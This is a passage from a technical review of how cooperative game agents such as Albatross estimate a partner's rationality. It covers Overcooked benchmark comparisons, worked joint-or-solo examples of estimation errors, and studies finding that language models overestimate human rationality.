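This calculation is for a small game and doesn't show that Albatross has the same fault. Joint-or-solo is an extreme case because helping is useful only if the ego agent takes the joint job. In Overcooked, fetching an onion can be useful whatever the other cook does, and the two assumptions then differ less. The rewards Albatross earned with fixed inputs are also evidence against a large mismatch, because the best input in most kitchens was close to the value the estimate settled on.

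Mahlau and colleagues found that Albatross earned less reward with highly rational proxy partners when it had to estimate their τ than when it received the true value. They attribute the gap to noise in the estimate, but a systematic bias could also lower the reward. A direct test would compare the estimate with the τ given to the proxy partner, rather than comparing rewards.

The fix is to take the probabilities of the partner's moves from the proxy's policy at each τ on a grid, so that the estimate and the response use the same equilibrium. In the example, τ = 0.65 then best fits 16 helps in 20, the proxy predicts that the partner will help 80% of the time, and the ego agent takes the joint job.

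The repaired estimator still relies on the partner having logit-equilibrium expectations. If the partner has τ = 0.35 and is certain that the ego agent will choose the joint job, the repaired estimate of 0.65 predicts its behaviour correctly in joint-or-solo but not in other tasks. In a task where helping is worth 4 more than not helping, whatever the ego agent does, the estimate would predict that the partner helps 93% of the time, when the true rate is 80%.

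### Acting on a belief

When the ego agent has a belief over several values of τ, it can average each action's payoff over that belief, which can lead to a different choice from using the average τ. In the earlier example, the ego agent believes that τ is equally likely to be 0, 0.25 or 1. If it announces the joint job before a round, partners with these values of τ help 50%, 73% and 98% of the time, respectively. If it announces the solo job, they each help 50% of the time.

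The average τ is about 0.42. A partner with that τ would help 84% of the time, which would make the joint job worth 3.36. But the average of the three help rates is 74%, which makes the joint job worth only 2.95. Using the average τ overstates the chance of help because extra rationality makes less and less difference once the partner helps almost every time.

A third method is to draw one value of τ from the belief and act as if it were correct. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that language-model agents behave more like this than like exact maximisers of expected payoff. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games under certain conditions, including that the players' initial beliefs don't rule out how the others actually play. In a cooperative game, that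 may still be a poor equilibrium. For example, in joint-or-solo, working alone while the partner always idles is a Nash equilibrium worth 3.

The ego agent can also plan ahead for what it will learn. In this example only the joint job is informative, because the partner's response to the solo job is the same for every τ. If the ego agent updates its belief after each round, the four methods compare as follows:

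| Method | Choice with one round left | First choice with two rounds left | Average total, one round | Average total, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average τ | Joint | Joint | 2.95 | 6.07 |
| Average the payoffs | Solo | Solo | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Draw one τ | Joint a third of the time | Joint a third of the time | 2.98 | 5.99 |
| Plan to learn | Solo | Joint | 3.00 | 6.07 |

The ego agent that averages payoffs without planning ahead would work alone forever, because it never sees anything that could change its belief. Using the average τ does well over two rounds only because it makes the agent too optimistic, which happens to lead it to experiment. Drawing one τ also makes the agent experiment sometimes, but it still sometimes takes the joint job in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns.

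Albatross's response network cannot take a belief about τ as input. An ego agent could use the trained networks to evaluate each action at several values of τ and average the results, which would account for uncertainty about the partner in the current move. But each result is computed as if τ were known from then on, so the average would not include the benefit of actions that reveal τ.

### Acting partly to learn

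The joint job loses 0.05 points in the first of the two rounds, but the partner's response makes the second round worth 0.12 points more on average. If the partner helps, the predicted chance of help rises to 79% and the ego agent takes the joint job again. If the partner idles, the prediction falls to 59% and the ego agent works alone.

Information is valuable here only if it could change the ego agent's action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of the well-known result that new information cannot lower the expected reward of an agent that then picks the best action, provided the available actions and their payoffs stay the same. In a game, testing the partner can still be a bad idea because the test may use up a round or change what the partner does next.

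A player can weigh these effects exactly by treating its belief as part of the state and planning over both. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that exploration then follows from ordinary planning, without an added bonus for learning. It also notes that a player in a game may give up reward to conceal its type. A partner with the same payoffs and no other goals has no reason to do this, but it may have reason to make its behaviour easier to read.

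Exact planning takes a lot of computation because the ego agent has to consider every belief it might reach as well as every state. Rewarding actions for the information they are expected to provide takes less. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for a leader that knows its softmax follower's rationality parameter but not the follower's costs. In one version, the leader chooses the action with the most Fisher information about those costs, observes the response and updates a maximum-likelihood estimate. A second version balances this information against the leader's own cost. In simulations with quadratic costs, the second version reached the Stackelberg equilibrium sooner than a leader that did not explore.

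Fisher information describes only what a response reveals near the current estimate, whereas mutual information measures the expected reduction in uncertainty over the whole belief. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) notes that mutual information is closer to what a Bayesian planner gains but Fisher information is easier to analyse. In the three-value example, one round of the joint job provides about 0.17 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify τ, and the solo job provides none.

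Neither measure depends on whether the information will affect a decision. Working alone is the right response to both τ = 0 and τ = 0.25, so learning which value is correct has no effect on the score. An information bonus would still reward the ego agent for running a test to find out.

A bonus for learning can nevertheless help an ego agent recover from a pessimistic estimate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies social dilemmas, where cooperation benefits the group but each player is tempted to defect. Players in its games sometimes take the wrong action by accident. After a spell of retaliation, agents with the bonus could return to cooperation even when their current beliefs didn't justify it, because cooperating was informative. At an error rate of 15%, agents that judged the other player only by its latest action mistook too many accidents for hostility, and neither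 the bonus nor a longer planning horizon could sustain cooperation.

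## Measured results in cooperative games

Mahlau and colleagues tested Albatross mainly in the five Overcooked kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed. The kitchens differ in how much the cooks depend on each other.

| Kitchen | Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small room where either cook can do every job | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook has a shorter path from the onions to a pot, the other from a pot to a serving counter | Dividing the work to suit |
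| Coordination Ring | A single loop of floor | Walking the same way round |
| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach the onions and dishes, the other the pots and serving counter | Passing everything across a counter |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

Counter Circuit most resembles joint-or-solo. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* that a cook who carries every onion round the loop can get a moderate score with any partner. Leaving onions on the central counter is faster, but fails if the partner doesn't pick them up. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone, so an agent that judges its partner to be weak has no safer job to switch to.

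### Scores with a behaviour-cloned partner

In the main test, Albatross played 400-step episodes with a behaviour-cloned partner. Mahlau and colleagues trained Albatross from five random seeds and swapped the cooks' starting positions every other episode. Averaged over the kitchens, Albatross scored 37.6% more than PECAN, the previous best system. It beat all six comparison methods in four kitchens, but not in Forced Coordination.

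Mahlau and colleagues explain that Forced Coordination is hard to learn because a cook who passes onions earns nothing until the other cook has learned to use them, and the other cook can't learn that until someone passes them. Albatross also trains with many partners whose τ is near 0, and it earns almost nothing with them in this kitchen.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with checkpoints from several self-play runs. In their version, a third of the checkpoints were untrained. With unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination, FCP averaged 57 points, against 73 for an agent trained with an imitation of human play. FCP scored higher in the other four kitchens. The researchers suspect that the untrained partners wasted a third of FCP's training. Albatross's weak result may therefore come from its training rather than its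 estimates.

The behaviour-cloned partner is a poor substitute for a person. Most of the actions it learned from are "do nothing", but Mahlau and colleagues removed the "stay" action, so it never chooses to wait, even when waiting would let the other cook pass. It also follows a fixed policy, which suits an estimator that assumes a constant τ, whereas a person would learn during the episode.

Mahlau and colleagues copied PECAN's game rules and partner setup, so their comparison with PECAN is closer than most. They warn that it is hard to tell which version of Overcooked other researchers used. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected published scores for play with human stand-ins and adjusted them to 400 steps. They list 157 for FCP but only 105 for PECAN. Scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

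### Partners that follow a script

Mahlau and colleagues also paired Albatross with scripted partners, which repeat one behaviour whether or not it helps. For example, one only puts onions in pots, and another leaves dishes all over the kitchen. These scripts were unlike any of the partners Albatross had trained with, which were all softmax-like.

The strongest competitor was Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023). HSP gives each training partner a private reward for certain events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. It samples many rewards at random, trains a partner on each and discards partners that behave alike. The final agent then learns to earn the ordinary game score with the remaining partners.

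| Kitchen | Partner's script | HSP | Albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 376.8 ± 9.9 | 342.5 ± 11.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots and delivers | 300.1 ± 4.1 | 309.2 ± 11.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions everywhere | 121.2 ± 12.6 | 143.9 ± 2.4 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes everywhere | 115.4 ± 7.4 | 117.4 ± 0.7 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions everywhere | 107.5 ± 3.5 | 119.6 ± 1.2 |
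| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes everywhere | 78.5 ± 4.1 | 78.9 ± 4.3 |

Albatross scored 19% and 11% higher than HSP with the two partners that left onions everywhere, and 9% lower with the partner that only filled pots. The other three differences are within the reported spread. Averaged over all six rows, Albatross scored 185 and HSP 183.

Mahlau and colleagues conclude that Albatross copes well with partners who violate its assumptions. In support of this, Albatross scored roughly as well as a method designed for partners with odd preferences. But the scores don't show that the estimate of τ was responsible. Albatross might also have done well because it had trained in untidy kitchens.

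### Four snakes in cooperative Tron

In a cooperative version of Tron, four snakes on an 11 × 11 board try to keep the whole group alive as long as possible. The partners were tree-search programs of varying strength. Albatross scored slightly higher than AlphaZero with weak partners, and the difference shrank as the partners got stronger. The board fills up quickly whatever the snakes do, so even a much better player could score only slightly higher.

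This comparison is more informative about rationality estimation than its small margin suggests, because Albatross is much more similar to AlphaZero than to PECAN. Mahlau and colleagues' version of AlphaZero for simultaneous moves also searches to a fixed depth and solves for logit equilibria, but it always uses the highest τ and has no rationality input. The two systems also differ in their training partners, because AlphaZero practises only with highly rational copies of itself. Albatross's advantage with weak partners could therefore come from having practised with them, from estimating their rationality, or from both.

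### The price of estimating τ

Mahlau and colleagues found that when Albatross plays with highly rational proxy partners, the reward it loses by having to estimate τ depends on the kitchen. When Albatross was given the true τ, it and a highly rational proxy earned about as much as two such proxies together, except in Asymmetric Advantages, where they earned less because the response model's training had not fully converged. In competitive Battlesnake, having to estimate τ made little difference.

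The partners in this test are favourable to Albatross, because it learned its responses by playing with the same proxy. People and scripted partners have no true τ to give the agent, so researchers cannot use the same method to measure how much performance it loses by estimating τ. The test also does not show how well an agent would do without any information about τ.

### What produced the gain over PECAN?

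Any of several differences between Albatross and PECAN could contribute to the 37.6%. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns from experience without searching ahead. Its training partners are random mixtures of policies from a population, and it classifies a partner's skill only at the start of each episode, from earlier play with the same partner. During training, Albatross searches one step ahead and plays with logit-equilibrium partners. It updates a continuous estimate of its partner's rationality after every move.

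The only ablation (a test that changes one component) of Albatross in Overcooked compared smooth with exact replies in Cramped Room. Testing the rationality input, τ, would require a second response model trained with the same search and partners but without τ. Albatross's network has no memory of earlier moves, so a third version should replace τ with a memory. If that version scored as well as the original, a general-purpose memory would be enough without an explicit estimate of rationality.

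Mahlau and colleagues found that fixing τ at a badly wrong value lowers the trained network's reward in most kitchens. This shows that the network uses τ, but not that it needs τ, because a network that has learned to rely on an input will usually do worse when that input is wrong. A network trained without τ might have learned to judge the partner from the state of the kitchen, for instance by noticing a finished soup that nobody has collected.

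Mahlau and colleagues also report the mutual information between the actions of Albatross and the proxy, which measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's. It was close to zero at τ = 0 and rose with τ. They read this as a sign that Albatross cooperates with rational partners and relies on itself with weak ones. However, a partner at τ = 0 acts at random, so its actions reveal nothing about anyone else's, whatever Albatross does. At higher τ, both cooks react to the same kitchen, which can correlate their actions even if neither takes the other into account.

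Other systems provide some indirect evidence. Lou and colleagues removed each component of PECAN in turn, including the skill classifier, and the scores fell, in some kitchens below those of the baseline method. This is the most direct support for the idea that judging a partner's skill helps. Ni and colleagues used the same pool of ten training partners for both their specialists and their all-purpose agent, so the specialists' advantage in most kitchens is unlikely to come from better partners. However, their types describe compatible strategies, not levels of rationality.

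Gonzales and colleagues tested whether training with noisy players is enough by itself to improve play with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, their agent trained towards a quantal response equilibrium did about as well with such partners as one trained towards a Nash equilibrium. They attribute the better results of their main method to its aversion to risk. The comparison suggests that modelling players as noisy does not automatically make an agent better with unfamiliar partners. It isn't evidence against estimating a partner's rationality, because none of these agents did so.

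### Unfamiliar situations

Many failures in Overcooked happen because the agent is in an unfamiliar state, which is a simpler cause than a wrong model of the partner. Gessler and colleagues report that when people played Cramped Room with the agents Carroll and colleagues had released, and put plates on several counters, the agents could stop in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion. The agents still had everything they needed to make soup, but they had rarely or never encountered a kitchen in that state.

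To test how much of the problem this explains, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen, then paired them with one another. They repeated the experiment with one change. Several times during training, they let the agents play together, saved every tenth state and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. No agent ever learned from playing with another agent. The average scores were:

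| Kitchen | Standard, with itself | Standard, with others | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starting states more than doubled the scores with unfamiliar agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and almost removed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from poor state coverage, meaning agents have practised in too few of the situations unfamiliar agents create. They consider the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

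"Largely" is more accurate for some kitchens than for others. In Coordination Ring, agents still scored 71 points less with others than with themselves, and in Counter Circuit 44 points less. These gaps could reflect incompatible conventions, such as walking opposite ways round the loop. The shared starting states might also have made the ten agents' habits more similar, in which case better coverage would not explain the whole improvement.

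The finding weakens the case that Albatross's scores come from estimating its partners' rationality. Albatross trains with partners ranging from nearly random to highly rational, and a nearly random cook leaves onions and dishes in strange places. This gives Albatross wide coverage of possible kitchen states, whether or not it has access to τ. That coverage could also explain its two clear wins over HSP, both with partners that scattered onions around the kitchen.

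The ten agents were all competent, so the experiment did not test how an agent handles a weak partner. Even an agent that has seen every state must decide whether to leave a finished soup to the other cook, and the right choice depends on how reliable that cook is.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make coordination itself difficult. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and there are several recipes. In some layouts, only one cook can see which recipe to make. Depending on the layout, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but reduces the team's reward, or must communicate it by putting the right ingredient in a pot. In other layouts, the cooks can learn what a signal means only by seeing whether a delivery succeeds.

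Training from varied starting states was not enough to make agents work well with others in these kitchens. In the simpler layout with a button, agents trained this way averaged 156 points with themselves and −17 with others. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. In the same layout, other-play, a method from Hu and colleagues that discourages arbitrary conventions, scored 4 with others, and FCP scored 46. With one partial exception, all four methods tested scored far below self-play when agents were paired with others in the six new layouts. The exception was varied starts in the simpler layout where cooks communicate through ingredients, which earned 112 with others and 170 in self-play.

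Mahlau and colleagues did not test Albatross in OvercookedV2, which came out later. Estimating a partner's rationality seems unlikely to solve OvercookedV2's layouts, because two careful cooks can fail by interpreting the same signal differently. Albatross would also need a way to represent what each cook doesn't know, since it was designed for games where every player sees the whole state.

### Adapting without a rationality parameter

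Three later systems cooperate with unfamiliar partners without estimating τ. None of the studies lists Albatross as a baseline, and their rules, partners and episode lengths differ, so their results can't be compared directly with Albatross's.

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network takes as input the current state and the last five episodes with a partner, and predicts the action a best response to that partner would take. It learned from 36 best-response agents, each trained with a partner that had its own hidden reward, as in HSP. The network's weights stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the past episodes in its input.

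Wang and colleagues tested CooT in five kitchens, with 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners in each. It averaged 69 points, compared with 56 for HSP. HSP did slightly better in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, but CooT did much better in Counter Circuit and in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes. CooT adapts more slowly than Albatross. It improves over roughly the first 15 episodes, whereas Albatross's estimate settles within a small part of one episode. When Wang and colleagues switched the partner without warning, CooT took one to six episodes to recover.

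Two of the baselines in this study summarise the partner's past play as a short list of numbers. They scored 40 and 36, both lower than plain HSP. Wang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose details that matter for coordination. A single τ loses even more detail, but the same problem may not apply to it because its meaning is fixed in advance, whereas the baselines had to learn what their numbers should represent. CooT's performance fell when it could read more than five episodes of history, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

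*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the kitchen instead of the partner. Its agent, CEC, learns by ordinary self-play in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts, not including the five standard kitchens. CEC still did better with unfamiliar agents in those five than agents that had trained in each one. In 100 other new kitchens, FCP and another specialised method, E3T, scored zero. These results fit the state-coverage explanation, since CEC did well without practising with a deliberately weak or varied set of partners.

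Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed HA², a system in which one network chooses the next job, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and a second network carries it out. The system does not estimate who its partner is or how well the partner plays. Dividing the work this way raised the average score with unfamiliar agents by 18% when the training partners came from an FCP population and by 48% when the training partner was an imitation of human play.

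### Results with people

All three systems have played with people, whereas Mahlau and colleagues tested Albatross only with programs.

Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight consecutive rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. MEP trains an agent with a deliberately varied population of partners, and the last agent in the table directly imitates the best responses in CooT's training data.

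| Agent | Average score with trained partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Direct imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |

HSP had the highest average score with trained partners and the lowest with people. The top three averages with trained partners were too close to rank, but they did not indicate that HSP would do so much worse than CooT with people.

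Jha and colleagues recruited 40 people for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in these kitchens. E3T is somewhat like Albatross in that it adds random errors to its training partner and learns to predict the partner's actions, but it doesn't estimate a rationality parameter. People nevertheless preferred CEC, rating it the most adaptive and least frustrating agent, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's readiness to adapt may lower the score when the person follows a poor strategy.

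In the HA² experiments, people played in all five kitchens. Each version of HA² scored at least 18% more than the matching agent without the split. The 47 people who compared the version trained with imitated human play to its matching agent preferred the HA² version 58% of the time, and the 24 who did the same for the version trained with an FCP population preferred it 65% of the time.

Albatross's 37.6% lead over PECAN was measured only with a human stand-in, and published scores collected by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give reason for caution about it. In those scores, FCP beat PECAN by 157 to 105 with stand-ins but trailed it by 119 to 134 with people. The studies differed in their stand-ins and training, so the reversal may have several causes, but the methods' order with stand-ins did not predict their order with people.

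## When the estimate is too high or too low

Even if a partner follows the softmax rule exactly, a short or unrepresentative record of its actions can give a wrong estimate of τ. The reward lost depends on the payoffs and on whether the partner's later moves correct the estimate.

### Playing with a fixed τ

In the fixed-τ test by Mahlau and colleagues, Albatross did best in four of the five kitchens when its input was close to the value the estimator settles on for the behaviour-cloned partner. In Counter Circuit, small errors had little effect on the reward, but a large overestimate lowered it significantly.

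The test probably overstates the harm from an overestimate in normal play. With the input fixed at 10, Albatross keeps leaving finished soups to a partner who doesn't deliver them, whereas a running estimator would lower the estimate after the partner's failures. The range of inputs may also allow larger overestimates than underestimates. If the partner's τ is 2, for example, the input can be 8 too high but only 2 too low.

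The exception was Forced Coordination, where higher inputs did better. Mahlau and colleagues again point to training, in which nearly random partners rarely earned any reward in this kitchen. A low input therefore selects behaviour that the network never learned properly, even if it describes the partner correctly. Distrust is also no use without a solo job to fall back on. If the solo job in joint-or-solo gave a reward of 0, the joint job would be the right choice with any partner who ever helped.

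### What each error loses in joint-or-solo

In joint-or-solo, an ego agent that trusts a random partner takes the joint job and earns 2 on average instead of 3. An ego agent that distrusts a perfect partner works alone and earns 3 instead of 4. Both errors lose 1 point per round, but only because the solo job happens to pay 3. With other payoffs for the solo job, the losses are:

| Solo job pays | Loss from trusting a random partner | Loss from distrusting a perfect partner |
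|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither error is worse in general, because the losses also depend on the mix of partners. In the original game, if 90% of partners are perfect and 10% are random, always trusting them loses an average of 0.1 points per round, and never trusting them loses 0.9.

Small errors in the estimate lose few points in this game. If the partner expects the joint job, an error loses points only when the estimate and the true τ are on opposite sides of 0.27, and near that threshold the two jobs earn almost the same. With a partner whose τ is 0.25, a slight overestimate loses about 0.08 points per round.

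### Why a low estimate can confirm itself

An ego agent that trusts a random partner soon detects its mistake. Suppose it starts with the joint job, re-estimates τ by maximum likelihood after every move, and then works alone unless the partner has helped more than three times as often as it has idled. With a random partner, it chooses the joint job for about 2.2 rounds on average before it first switches to working alone, and loses about 2.2 points as a result.

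A low estimate is harder to correct because working alone makes the partner's choice irrelevant to the score. Take a partner with τ = 0.5 who expects the ego agent to repeat its last job. After seeing the joint job, this partner helps 88% of the time. After seeing the solo job, it helps half the time, but the estimator still scores its moves as if it expected the joint job. Ten rounds might go like this:

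| Round | Ego agent's job | Partner | Score | Estimate of τ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint | Helps | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | Joint | Idles | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Solo | Helps | 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Solo | Idles | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Solo | Helps | 3 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Solo | Idles | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Solo | Helps | 3 | 0.07 |
| 8 | Solo | Idles | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | Solo | Helps | 3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | Solo | Idles | 3 | 0 |

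The partner idled in round 2 because of a slip, which it makes 12% of the time. That was enough to make the ego agent work alone, and the partner responded to this from round 4 on. Staying with the joint job from round 3 would have earned an average of 3.52 points per round, for a total about 4.2 points higher over the eight rounds.

A real partner wouldn't alternate so neatly. If its moves from round 4 on were coin tosses, the estimate would have a 28% chance of rising above 0.27 by round 10, mostly because the partner might help in both rounds 4 and 5. A later recovery is much less likely, since after the ten rounds in the table the partner would have to help 11 times in a row for the estimate to recover.

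The trap exists only in games where the ego agent's best reply to a random partner is the action that makes the partner's choice irrelevant. In the matrix game from Mahlau and colleagues, the ambitious action averages 2 with a random partner and the safer one averages 1.5, so an ego agent with an estimate of 0 still takes the ambitious action.

Mahlau and colleagues pair an optimistic ego agent in this game with a "tit for tat" partner, which copies the ego agent's last action but starts by not cooperating. They write that both players settle on the safer action, which would score 2, but their table lists scores of 4. If the estimate can't go below 0, the ego agent repeats the ambitious action after the failed first round, the partner copies it, and both score 4 from then on.

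In joint-or-solo, a similar partner leads to the opposite result. The ego agent starts with the joint job, the partner idles, and the estimate falls to 0. In the next round, the ego agent works alone while the partner helps, copying the ego agent's first-round choice. After one idle and one help, the estimate is still 0, so the ego agent keeps working alone and the partner idles. From then on, they earn 3 per round instead of 4.

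### Escaping a low estimate

One remedy is to start optimistically and give that optimism some weight. An initial value that disappears after the first observed move, like the one in Albatross, can't prevent a single idle from setting the estimate to 0. A prior can. The ego agent could start with an imaginary record of 8 helps and 1 idle, for example, and add the real moves to it:

| Starting record | Chance of ever giving up on the τ = 0.5 partner | Average rounds of the joint job before giving up on a random partner |
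|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 2.2 |
| 8 helps, 1 idle | 9% | 5.7 |

Starting with an optimistic estimate of the partner's rationality makes the ego agent much less likely to abandon a good partner, but the agent loses about 3.5 more points when the partner is random.

Another remedy is to try the joint job occasionally. A one-round trial is useless with the partner in the example, who would still expect the solo job and would start helping more often only in the second round. Even then, an estimator that counts the whole record would need a long run of rounds in which the partner helps before its estimate changed much.

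The ego agent can avoid this by ignoring uninformative moves. If the partner expected the solo job in rounds 4 to 10, helping and idling had equal payoffs, so the ego agent should leave those moves out of the likelihood. That leaves 2 helps and 1 idle, which give an estimate of 0.17. The ego agent still works alone, but a three-round trial can now correct the error. The first round of the trial is uninformative. If the partner helps in the next two, which happens 78% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.35 and the ego agent stays with the joint job.

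To ignore the right moves, the ego agent has to know what the partner expected. If the partner idled because it was careless and wasn't watching, ignoring those moves would discard good evidence. Forgetting old moves instead would only speed up the recovery once a trial had begun, because the misleading moves in this example are the recent ones.

### When mistakes look like intentions

In reward learning, where a robot infers what a person wants from their choices, the direction of the error matters more. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave feedback in small grid worlds by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping the robot. One robot assumed a rationality parameter of 1, another fitted the value to calibration data, and a third knew the true value. When feedback was very noisy, 1 was too high, and the robot that assumed it did much worse than the other two, which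 performed about equally. Assuming too low a value did less harm.

An observer who overestimates a partner's rationality, τ, mistakes its errors for intentions. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want an onion or a dish, and a step towards the wanted item is worth 1 more than a step towards the other. The cook takes one step towards the dishes. An observer who assumes τ = 0.5 infers a 62% chance that the cook wants a dish, while one who assumes τ = 5 infers a 99.3% chance. If the cook's true τ is 0.5, 38% of such steps are towards the wrong item, so the second observer is far too confident.

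Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version. If a person's choice is worth g less than the best one, its probability under the person's true reward function is at most exp(−τg), where τ is the assumed rationality. A higher τ therefore makes a mistake stronger evidence against the true reward function.

They also argue that an underestimate is harmless when the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood answer for any assumed τ. The proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, which also depends on the reward function. A reward function that favours the chosen option more strongly than the true one does can therefore have a higher likelihood. At an assumed τ of 0, every reward function fits equally well, so the robot learns nothing. An underestimate therefore slows learning, but it is less likely than an overestimate to lead to a confident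 wrong answer.

Underestimates also matter more when the robot chooses its own questions. In one simulation, people's rationality was very low for demonstrations (0.1) and very high for comparisons (10). A robot that assumed a value of 1 for both trusted the demonstrations too much and the comparisons too little. Using the right values was particularly important when the robot was deciding what to ask. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting the rationality parameter improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

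These findings apply only partly to a cooperative game with a public score. The ego agent already knows that a delivered soup is worth 20 points, and the partner's mistakes won't change that belief. In such a game, overestimating the partner's rationality makes the ego agent mispredict the partner's actions, and whether this is worse than underestimating it depends on the payoffs. But the partner may have a hidden convention or current job, as the cook in the example does. An ego agent that infers these from a few steps can misread mistakes just as a reward learner can.

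Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower the rationality parameter for individual judgments instead of for a whole person. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between answers. Another language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an initial value. The parameter for that choice is then

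τ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

so it falls from near 1 towards 0 as D passes the threshold θ, and the constant k controls how sharply. Horter and colleagues tested this on data in which biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones by three to one. The resulting models preferred unbiased answers significantly more often than models trained without the adjustment. An ego agent could similarly give less weight to moves that a partner made in a hurry, if it could recognise them.

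### Do language models overestimate people?

A language model that acts as the ego agent may predict its partner without any explicit τ, so its built-in assumptions about people matter. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 decisions between two gambles. A perfectly rational player, in their analysis, always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions had these correlations:

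| Model | With the rational choice | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted choices as if people had a very high τ. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational choice, so the overestimate depends on how the model reaches its answer. With reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions followed the pattern of people's choices slightly better, with the correlation rising from 0.60 to 0.64, but they were too extreme, and the mean squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people had chosen than its predictions for people were.

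People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second task, the language models judged how strongly different choices showed that someone liked a particular item. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were close to those of a model that assumes rational choice. A designer who checks whether a language model's view of its partner looks plausible may therefore miss the overestimate.

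Evidence from guessing games is more mixed. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the others to be perfectly rational too choose numbers at or near 0. Four of the five models guessed lower than people had in the original experiments, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate their opponents.

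However, a player who predicts the average correctly should also guess below it. A fairer test compares the models' guesses with the winning target, which is the fraction multiplied by the people's average:

| Human opponents | Fraction | People's average | Target | Averages of the four models | Llama's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 to 16.9 | 42.1 |
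| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 9.8 to 21.2 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 13.5 to 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 2.7 to 7.4 | 37.8 |

The four models clearly guessed too low against the conference audience and in the second row. In the first row their guesses were on both sides of the target, and against the economics students three of the four guessed too high. Llama, by contrast, always guessed too high. The prompt said that each model had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so in some answers the model may have imitated such a player instead of predicting what one would do.

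The published version of the study tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart".

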